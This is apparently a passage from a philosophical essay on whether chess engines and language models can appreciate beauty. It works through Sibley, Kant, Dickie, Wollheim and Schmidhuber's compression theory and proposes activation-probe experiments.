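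A model could pass all of these tests through good analysis of chess and of human taste. To look for an internal response, researchers would have to examine the activations, and QUEEN is convenient for this because its words draw directly on Leela's activations. They could train a probe for beauty on matched pairs, strengthen the pattern it reads, and see whether QUEEN's praise increases while its claims about the position stay the same. They would also need to check that they hadn't just made the word "beautiful" more likely, for example by asking the model, without aesthetic terms, which of two solutions it would show to a friend. If strengthening the pattern also changed that choice, it would be evidence of a response that goes beyond vocabulary, though not that the model experiences anything.

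## What would count as appreciation

Suppose a probe found a pattern in QUEEN's activations that changed both the praise QUEEN wrote and the solution it would show to a friend. People could still disagree about whether QUEEN appreciated the solution, because they disagree about what appreciation requires. Philosophers have proposed that a judge must tell better from worse, perceive qualities that no rule determines, attend to the work without an interest in gain, know it first-hand, or feel pleasure in it. They were thinking of people judging mostly paintings, poems and music, so some of these requirements need adjusting before they fit a chess program.

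Four kinds of system make useful test cases: a value function trained on game results, such as AlphaZero's; a scorer that follows written rules of beauty, such as Chesthetica; a generator rewarded for counter-intuitive puzzles, such as Google DeepMind's; and a language model.

### Predicting what people like

Telling better from worse is the easiest requirement to test. A system meets it if it ranks new examples roughly as good judges do. Chesthetica does this to some extent for short checkmates. A value function also ranks positions, but by strength rather than beauty.

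The clearest success comes from pictures. *Beauty is in the eye of the machine*, by Zhang and Kreiman, describes an experiment by Iigaya and colleagues in which people rated how much they liked artworks on a four-point scale. The researchers took a network that could already recognise objects in photographs and retrained only its last layers on some of the ratings. The network learned to predict how much people liked the artworks, and it also captured thirteen features the researchers had earlier defined by hand, such as hue, contrast and the presence of people.

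Zhang and Kreiman expect sceptics to answer that machines have no preferences of their own. The sceptics have a point, because predicting a preference is different from having one. A wine merchant who never drinks could learn which bottles each customer will enjoy. Most philosophers who write about taste therefore require more than accurate ranking.

### Sibley's man without taste

Sibley (1959), in *Aesthetic Concepts*, separates two kinds of remark about a work of art. Anyone with normal eyesight can see that a vase is pale and thin, but it takes taste to see that it is delicate. The delicacy depends on the colour and shape, but no list of such features guarantees it, since a vase with all of them might be insipid. Sibley contrasts this with intelligence, where being good at chess can count only towards calling someone intelligent. Rules for aesthetic words can only rule a word out. For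 example, a painting entirely in pale pastels can't be garish.

Chess seems to fit this account. Economy and a unique solution usually count towards beauty, but Levitt and Friedgood's one-move checkmate shows that they don't guarantee it.

Sibley then imagines a man who has no taste and wants to hide it. He observes what other people call delicate, works out some rules and often says the right thing. In Sibley's words, he has "not seen, but guessed". He can be found out because a slight change in the object can ruin his calculations, and because people can trick him into believing that something is delicate by inventing an explanation.

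Chesthetica closely resembles this man, because Iqbal took its principles from what chess authors had praised. DeepMind's theme detectors showed the first weakness when they misclassified defensive moves as attacking retreats.

A neural network is a harder case because nobody writes its rules. It learns from examples, and Sibley says people learn aesthetic words that way too. He would presumably reply that the man without taste also generalises from examples, and still only guesses. But if the human brain is a physical system, a complicated function also links the board to a person's response. The existence of such a function therefore can't by itself show that a network is only guessing while a person sees the aesthetic quality.

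The two weaknesses are more useful because researchers can test for them. They can test for the first by adding a black pawn to the Saavedra study. To test for the second, they could tell a language model that a routine rook move is beautiful because it clears a diagonal for the queen, in a position where the queen has already left the board. A model that accepts this explanation is like Sibley's man. A model that rejects many such explanations and accepts sound ones at least grasps how the praise depends on the position.

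### Attending without an interest in gain

The best-known requirement, that the pleasure be disinterested, comes from Immanuel Kant's 1790 book on judgement. In *On the Aesthetic Taste*, Kant imagines being asked whether he finds a palace beautiful. He could reply that he dislikes things made to be stared at, that the great waste the people's labour on such luxuries, or that on a desert island he would be content with a hut. All of this may be true, but it doesn't answer the question, which is whether looking at the palace pleases him, however little he cares whether it exists. Disinterested pleasure, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant Aesthetics and Teleology* explains, neither depends on a desire for the object nor produces one.

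Kant adds that hunger makes everything taste good, so we learn who has taste only after people have eaten. The chess equivalent would be to ask players about a move once they have nothing to win or lose by it.

Kant's account fits chess badly where it says that finding a thing beautiful requires no concept of what it ought to be. His examples are flowers and ornamental foliage, but nobody can see the beauty of Réti's study without knowing that White needs a draw. A looser version is more plausible for chess, in which the viewer uses the aim of the game to understand the moves but gains nothing from the result.

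Later writers treated disinterestedness as a way of paying attention rather than a kind of pleasure, an idea Dickie (1964) attacked in *The Myth of the Aesthetic Attitude*. He imagines Jones listening to a piece of music to prepare for an exam, while Smith listens with no such purpose. Either man may enjoy the music or be bored by it. Dickie argues that they listen in the same way despite their different motives, because there is only one way to listen, though people can do it with more or less attention.

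Van der Berg replies in *The Motivational Structure of Appreciation* that a motive can guide an activity as well as start it. If the exam steers Jones towards the features he will have to describe, his listening takes a different course from Smith's. Van der Berg therefore holds that a theory of appreciation should explain how the motive changes what happens next, and he bases his own explanation on games. People often adopt a game's goal for the sake of pursuing it. He argues that in appreciation people likewise adopt goals of thought for the sake of the thinking that results.

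Someone who solves chess studies for fun tries hard to find the win but refuses a friend's offer to tell them the answer, because they value the thinking itself. In ordinary problem-solving, the thinking is a means to the answer. An engine's search is also a means to the answer, so it has no purpose once an endgame database supplies the result.

Van der Berg acknowledges a limit to his account. People can attend in this way to things with no aesthetic interest, and they can register that something is elegant without attending in this way. A scorer or a probe might therefore detect an aesthetic quality without appreciating it.

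Other critics reject the ideal of detachment. *Berleant's Critique of Aesthetic Disinterestedness Revisited, Again* (2025) describes Arnold Berleant's long effort to replace it with a model of active engagement. *On the Interest in Beauty and Disinterest* argues that disinterested pleasure does little to explain why beauty matters so much to people. If Berleant is right, a competitor who badly wants to win may appreciate a combination because of that involvement, and a program's pursuit of wins would not by itself rule out appreciation.

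### First-hand acquaintance

Richard Wollheim held that judgements of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience of the object, and that one person can pass them to another only within very narrow limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) calls this the acquaintance principle and traces it to Kant. Kant writes in *The Critique of Judgement* that a hundred voices praising a poem can't force a reader to find it beautiful. Their praise may make him doubt his taste, but it can't show him that his judgement is wrong.

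The principle is controversial, partly because a good photograph seems enough for some judgements about a painting. Sauchelli, in *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics*, defends it against another kind of counterexample, conceptual art. Much of the dispute is about beliefs, such as whether a reader may believe on a critic's word that a film is good. Even philosophers who allow such beliefs agree that testimony can't provide appreciation.

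Chess avoids the problem of reproductions. A diagram or a line of notation contains the whole position, so a program has the same access to it as anyone. But if beauty belongs to a move-set, a program can have the position without being acquainted with the beautiful thing. A value function receives the starting position of Réti's study, and its activations may or may not carry information about the king's route. Chesthetica receives the complete solution, while a language model whose praise for the study comes from books has only testimony.

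Robert Hopkins offers a more demanding version, in which a person has a right to an aesthetic belief only if they grasp the reasons for it. Researchers could test for something similar by asking a language model to choose the more beautiful of two new chess studies and explain why, then telling it, falsely, that most grandmasters prefer the other. A model with taste of its own might look at the studies again, but it would not simply switch its choice and invent new reasons.

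### Felt pleasure

For Kant, a judgement of taste depends on feeling. A cook may show that a diner likes every ingredient in a dish, but the diner still has to taste the dish to judge it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* likewise treats a judgement of taste as necessarily based on pleasure or displeasure. Kant also restricts beauty to beings that are both animal and rational, which would exclude pure spirits and, presumably, any program without something like animal sensation.

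Kant describes pleasure as the consciousness that a mental state tends to keep itself going, and he says this is why people linger over beautiful things. Researchers could look for this tendency in a machine by letting a language model choose freely which positions to examine again and checking whether it returns to the beautiful ones. But a program stuck in a loop also keeps its own state going, and nobody thinks it enjoys this, so the tendency without consciousness would not be enough to show pleasure.

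| Requirement | Value function | Rule-based scorer | Puzzle generator | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells better from worse | By strength | By beauty, in part | By difficulty and a single solution | By beauty, to an unknown extent |
| Perceives what no rule fixes | No evidence | No, it applies rules | No evidence | Open to test |
| Attends without interest in gain | Its training concerns only results | It has no interest in gain, but no motive guides it | Its training rewards passing the tests | Unclear |
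| Knows the thing at first hand | Has the position, perhaps not the solution | Has the solution | Composes the position, while an engine solves it | Sometimes has only other people's words |
| Feels pleasure | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Only its own statements |

The scorer's entry for interest in gain shows why that requirement can't stand alone. Chesthetica doesn't care who wins, but neither does a thermometer.

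### The argument from results

The most common reason for denying that AlphaZero appreciates chess concerns the purpose of its evaluations. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. To appreciate a thing is to value some of its qualities for their own sake.
2. A value function trained on results rates a position's qualities only as predictors of the result.
3. Whatever rates qualities only as predictors does not value them for their own sake.
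4. So a value function trained on results does not appreciate positions.

Step 1 doesn't require perfect detachment. Jones can care about his exam and also value the music for itself, so Dickie's example doesn't refute Step 1. Berleant's competitor could do the same.

Step 3 is hard to deny, since a forecaster can use dark clouds to predict rain without valuing them. A value function may not even value winning. Reversing one sign would have made Samuel's checkers program try to lose. Similarly, an engine could use AlphaZero's network unchanged but always pick the move with the worst evaluation. The network would still give each position the same evaluation, so the pursuit of wins must come from the rule that selects the move with the highest evaluation.

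Step 2 needs close examination because training rewards accurate predictions of the result but doesn't guarantee that the network computes nothing else. Leela's preference for safe moves led it to reject winning sacrifices, and AlphaZero's choice in the Ruy Lopez varied between training runs. A network could in principle overrate beautiful positions as well, though nobody has shown that one does. Such a bias would not be enough for appreciation, because a system can consistently overrate things with a certain feature without admiring that feature.

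*Machine creativity*, a 2016 article by the chess journalist Albert Silver, quotes the former world champion Viswanathan Anand as saying that computers had taught him "that a lot of moves that I thought were ugly are very strong". Anand could learn that a move is strong and still find it ugly, because he judges strength and beauty separately. A value function has no separate judgment of beauty. When it learns that a type of position wins more often than it had predicted, it raises the only number it has for that position.

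One objection is that human taste may also have developed because it was useful. Zhang and Kreiman suggest that taste combines evolution, culture and individual differences. Suppose natural selection favoured a liking for certain patterns only because it helped people survive and have children. Step 2 would then imply that people rate those patterns only as predictors of survival, and that nobody appreciates anything.

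The reply is that the origin of a preference does not determine what the preference is for. People probably evolved to like sweetness because sugar supplies energy, but someone who chooses a diet drink likes the sweetness knowing that the energy isn't there. Similarly, a person can enjoy Réti's study without expecting any benefit from it.

This reply is sound, but it also weakens the case against the value function. If the origin of an evaluation doesn't determine its content, then we can't tell what a network's evaluations are about from the fact that it learned from results. The argument needs evidence about the trained network. The available evidence supports step 2 fairly well, because the output estimates results and no experiment has found a separate response to beauty. It doesn't prove that training on results can never produce such a response.

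### A player who gives up a sure win

One way to look for a response to beauty that is separate from concern for the result is to offer a player a choice in which the more beautiful line is less likely to win. Suppose the plain line certainly wins, and the beautiful one wins nine times in ten and otherwise draws. On the scale from −1 to 1, their values are 1 and 0.9. A player who cares only about the result takes the plain line. A player who also gives the beautiful line a bonus *k* for its beauty chooses it when 0.9 + *k* is greater than 1, which means *k* must be above 0.1.

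A player who knowingly chooses a more beautiful line over one with better odds does something that an engine accurately following its value function never would. The choice seems to show that the player values beauty for its own sake, although they may want a brilliancy prize or applause, or may have misjudged the risk. The evidence is stronger if the game is private, the player can state the odds correctly, and they choose differently when a small change spoils the line's beauty.

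Even then, a programmer could produce the same behaviour in an afternoon by making the engine add 0.2 times Chesthetica's score, rescaled from 0 to 1, to each evaluation. The engine would then give up sure wins for high-scoring lines. Something other than the result would affect its choices, but it would still judge beauty as Sibley's man does.

A player can appreciate a beautiful line without giving up a win to play it. A professional who needs the money can see that another line is more beautiful and still play the plain one. This fits Kant's account, in which pleasure in beauty creates no desire for the object. So refusing to give up a win is weak evidence that a player has no taste.

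### Schmidhuber's theory of compression

In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposes a bonus that doesn't depend on human rules of beauty. He starts from the idea that an observer finds a thing beautiful when they can describe it briefly using what they already know. If a face is close to the average of the faces a person has seen, they can describe it with only a few corrections to that average. Similarly, a mathematician may enjoy a proof because it is short.

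Schmidhuber, in *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, defines the beauty *B* of data *D* for an observer *O* at time *t* as the negative of the number of bits the observer needs to encode it:

*B*(*D*, *O*(*t*)) = −(bits that *O* needs to encode *D* at time *t*)

The minus sign makes shorter descriptions more beautiful. Interest is the improvement in *B* from one moment to the next:

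*I*(*D*, *O*(*t*)) = *B*(*D*, *O*(*t*)) − *B*(*D*, *O*(*t* − 1))

Something is interesting when it has a pattern that the observer doesn't yet know but can learn. A dark room is easy to describe and a screen of random noise is impossible to compress, but both are boring because the observer has nothing to learn from either.

In the main line of Réti's study, for example, White has 4, 9, 9, 6, 8 and 8 legal moves at the six turns. A viewer who knows the rules and Black's replies but sees no pattern needs log<sub>2</sub> 124,416, or about 16.9 bits, to specify one of the 4 × 9 × 9 × 6 × 8 × 8 = 124,416 sequences. Suppose the viewer then realises the king is heading for both pawns at once, and can give each correct move a probability of 80 percent. Each move then takes −log<sub>2</sub> 0.8, or about 0.32 bits, so all six take about 1.9 bits.

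| Viewer | Bits needed | Beauty *B* | Interest *I* |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first sight | 16.9 | −16.9 | |
| On seeing the double purpose | 1.9 | −1.9 | 15.0 |
| The next day | 1.9 | −1.9 | 0 |

The table leaves out the bits needed to store the idea. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) includes the length of the observer's model in the total. If the idea takes 20 bits to store and saves 15 on each study that uses it, the observer is 5 bits behind after the first study and 10 bits ahead after the second. This may partly explain why players value ideas that recur in many positions more than isolated tricks.

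The theory is attractive for chess partly because, like Levitt and Friedgood's idea of tension, it explains why the same study can bore one player and baffle another. It also leads to a program that aims at something besides winning. Schmidhuber's agents receive an external reward, which in chess would be the result, and an internal reward for *I*, so such an agent might give up a sure win for a line from which it would learn more.

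It also faces several objections:

- Short descriptions are often dull. The one-move checkmate with a rook takes very few bits. Schmidhuber can answer that he compares only similar things, and that aesthetic reward comes from *I* rather than *B*, but then *B* is a poor definition of beauty.
- Learning is often dull too. A student who memorises the procedure for a tedious endgame makes progress in prediction without finding the endgame beautiful.
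- People return to old favourites. The theory predicts that interest in the Saavedra study falls to zero once a player knows it fully, yet players go on showing it to one another. They may keep noticing new details, but the theory then needs some way of checking this.
- An engine can generate almost any solution from a short program that searches for the best move. By length alone, ugly solutions would be about as beautiful as elegant ones. Schmidhuber's 2010 paper offers a partial remedy, a measure that adds one bit each time the running time doubles. A search that takes a thousand times as long as using the idea would then cost about 10 extra bits.

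Schmidhuber also sets aside beauty that comes from emotion or outside reward, such as the beauty of a song that recalls a first kiss. That would exclude the drama Lasker enjoyed in chess and some of the admiration for Kotov's courage.

None of the four systems has everything the theory requires. AlphaZero's network improves its predictions during training, but the program gets no reward for the improvement, and nothing directs it towards positions that would increase that improvement. After training, the weights no longer change, so *I* is zero for every position. On this theory, a finished network could find things beautiful but never interesting. A language model may predict better as it reads more of a conversation, though it gets no reward for that either.

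DeepMind's puzzle generator comes closer, but its reward had a flaw similar to one Schmidhuber had found in his own work. In 1990 he rewarded his agents for prediction errors. He later recognised that this would attract them to noise, and in 1991 he rewarded improvement in prediction instead. DeepMind's generator could earn reward for puzzles with pointless checks. A reward based on improvement would go to puzzles whose solutions help a learning program solve other puzzles, and pointless checks would presumably teach it very little.

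### A table of every expert's ratings

The clearest example of meeting some of the requirements but not others is an imaginary program with a lookup table of every published chess study and the rating each expert gave it. When asked about one of these studies, the program finds the entry and prints the rating. Because the table has a separate column for each expert, the program matches every expert's ratings exactly, including where the experts disagree.

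The table of ratings tells better from worse as well as anything could, but it fails by every other standard. It contains no generalisations, whereas Sibley's man at least formed some. It is exactly the kind of collection of votes that Kant denied could be a basis for taste. Wollheim would call it a store of testimony. In Schmidhuber's terms it compresses nothing, because each rating from 1 to 10 takes log<sub>2</sub> 10, or about 3.3 bits, and a million ratings take a million times as much.

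An obvious test would be to give the program a new study that has no entry in its table. A defender could extend the table to every possible position and solution, with the ratings experts would have given. No machine could store such a table, but the example is about principle. The program would then pass any test based only on its answers. It would lower its rating of the Saavedra study if a pawn were added on h7, because that position has its own entry.

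Most people still feel that the table appreciates nothing, and they can explain why without mentioning experience. Its entries are independent, so someone could change the rating for the position with the extra pawn and leave the original's rating alone, whereas a person who understood the stalemate would have to reconsider both. The experts who supplied the ratings did the appreciating.

A trained network lies somewhere between the table and a person. The network that learned to predict how much people like artworks had to generalise to pictures outside its training data, so it captured some of the regularities behind the ratings, but the ratings still came from people. Zhang and Kreiman imagine a later kind of model that has the visual experiences of a growing child and develops preferences without any rated examples. A chess program that developed preferences without rated examples would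 be much harder to dismiss as a store of other people's opinions.

### What each view would accept as proof

People who hold a functional view define appreciation by what a state does. In *The Creativity of Computers at Play*, Moffat takes an extreme position of this kind about creativity, judging the product and ignoring the producer. He gave a modest chess program two problems by the grandmaster Susan Polgar. It solved them in 0.2 and 0.7 seconds, and he concluded that on this limited test it was more creative than any human expert. He is right to warn against treating a process as inferior just because it differs from ours. But appreciation leaves no product on the board to judge, since two people can play the same move even if only one of them finds it beautiful.

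A more careful functional view looks at how the program is organised internally. Its supporters would look for a state that responds to the qualities people call beautiful in new positions, changes when the relations between the pieces change, and guides attention and choice even when nothing depends on the result. They would also check that altering this state changes the program's attention and choices. If a program passed all these tests, they would say that it appreciates chess, and that requiring an inner feeling as well adds nothing. Van der Berg's theory of attention partly fits this view, since it doesn't require pleasure. The lookup table fails on this view because its entries are unconnected.

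On an experience-based view, the same results would show only that the program behaves and processes information like something that appreciates chess. To appreciate chess, the program must also feel something. Supporters can point out that a diner must taste a dish to appreciate it, and that it is odd to say someone enjoyed a chess study but felt nothing. No experiment on behaviour alone would satisfy them. They would need a well-supported theory of which physical systems have experiences, evidence that the program is such a system, and reason to think that the beauty of the position causes the program's pleasure. The last condition matters because a program might enjoy winning without caring how it wins.

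An agent can compress its history better with an internal symbol for itself, and Schmidhuber says we could call the agent conscious whenever it uses that symbol. People with a functional view of consciousness may find this reasonable. Others will object that having such a symbol lets a system keep track of itself but doesn't show that it feels anything.

Each view has a drawback. On the functional view, a system may count as appreciative even if it has no experiences. The experience-based view sets a standard that nobody can currently apply to a machine, and that people apply to each other only by assuming that similar bodies and behaviour go with similar feelings. On either view, the first experiments should test whether any state inside a program responds to beauty apart from winning. If none does, the program does not appreciate chess on the functional view, and on the experience-based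 view there is no sign of an aesthetic feeling to explain.
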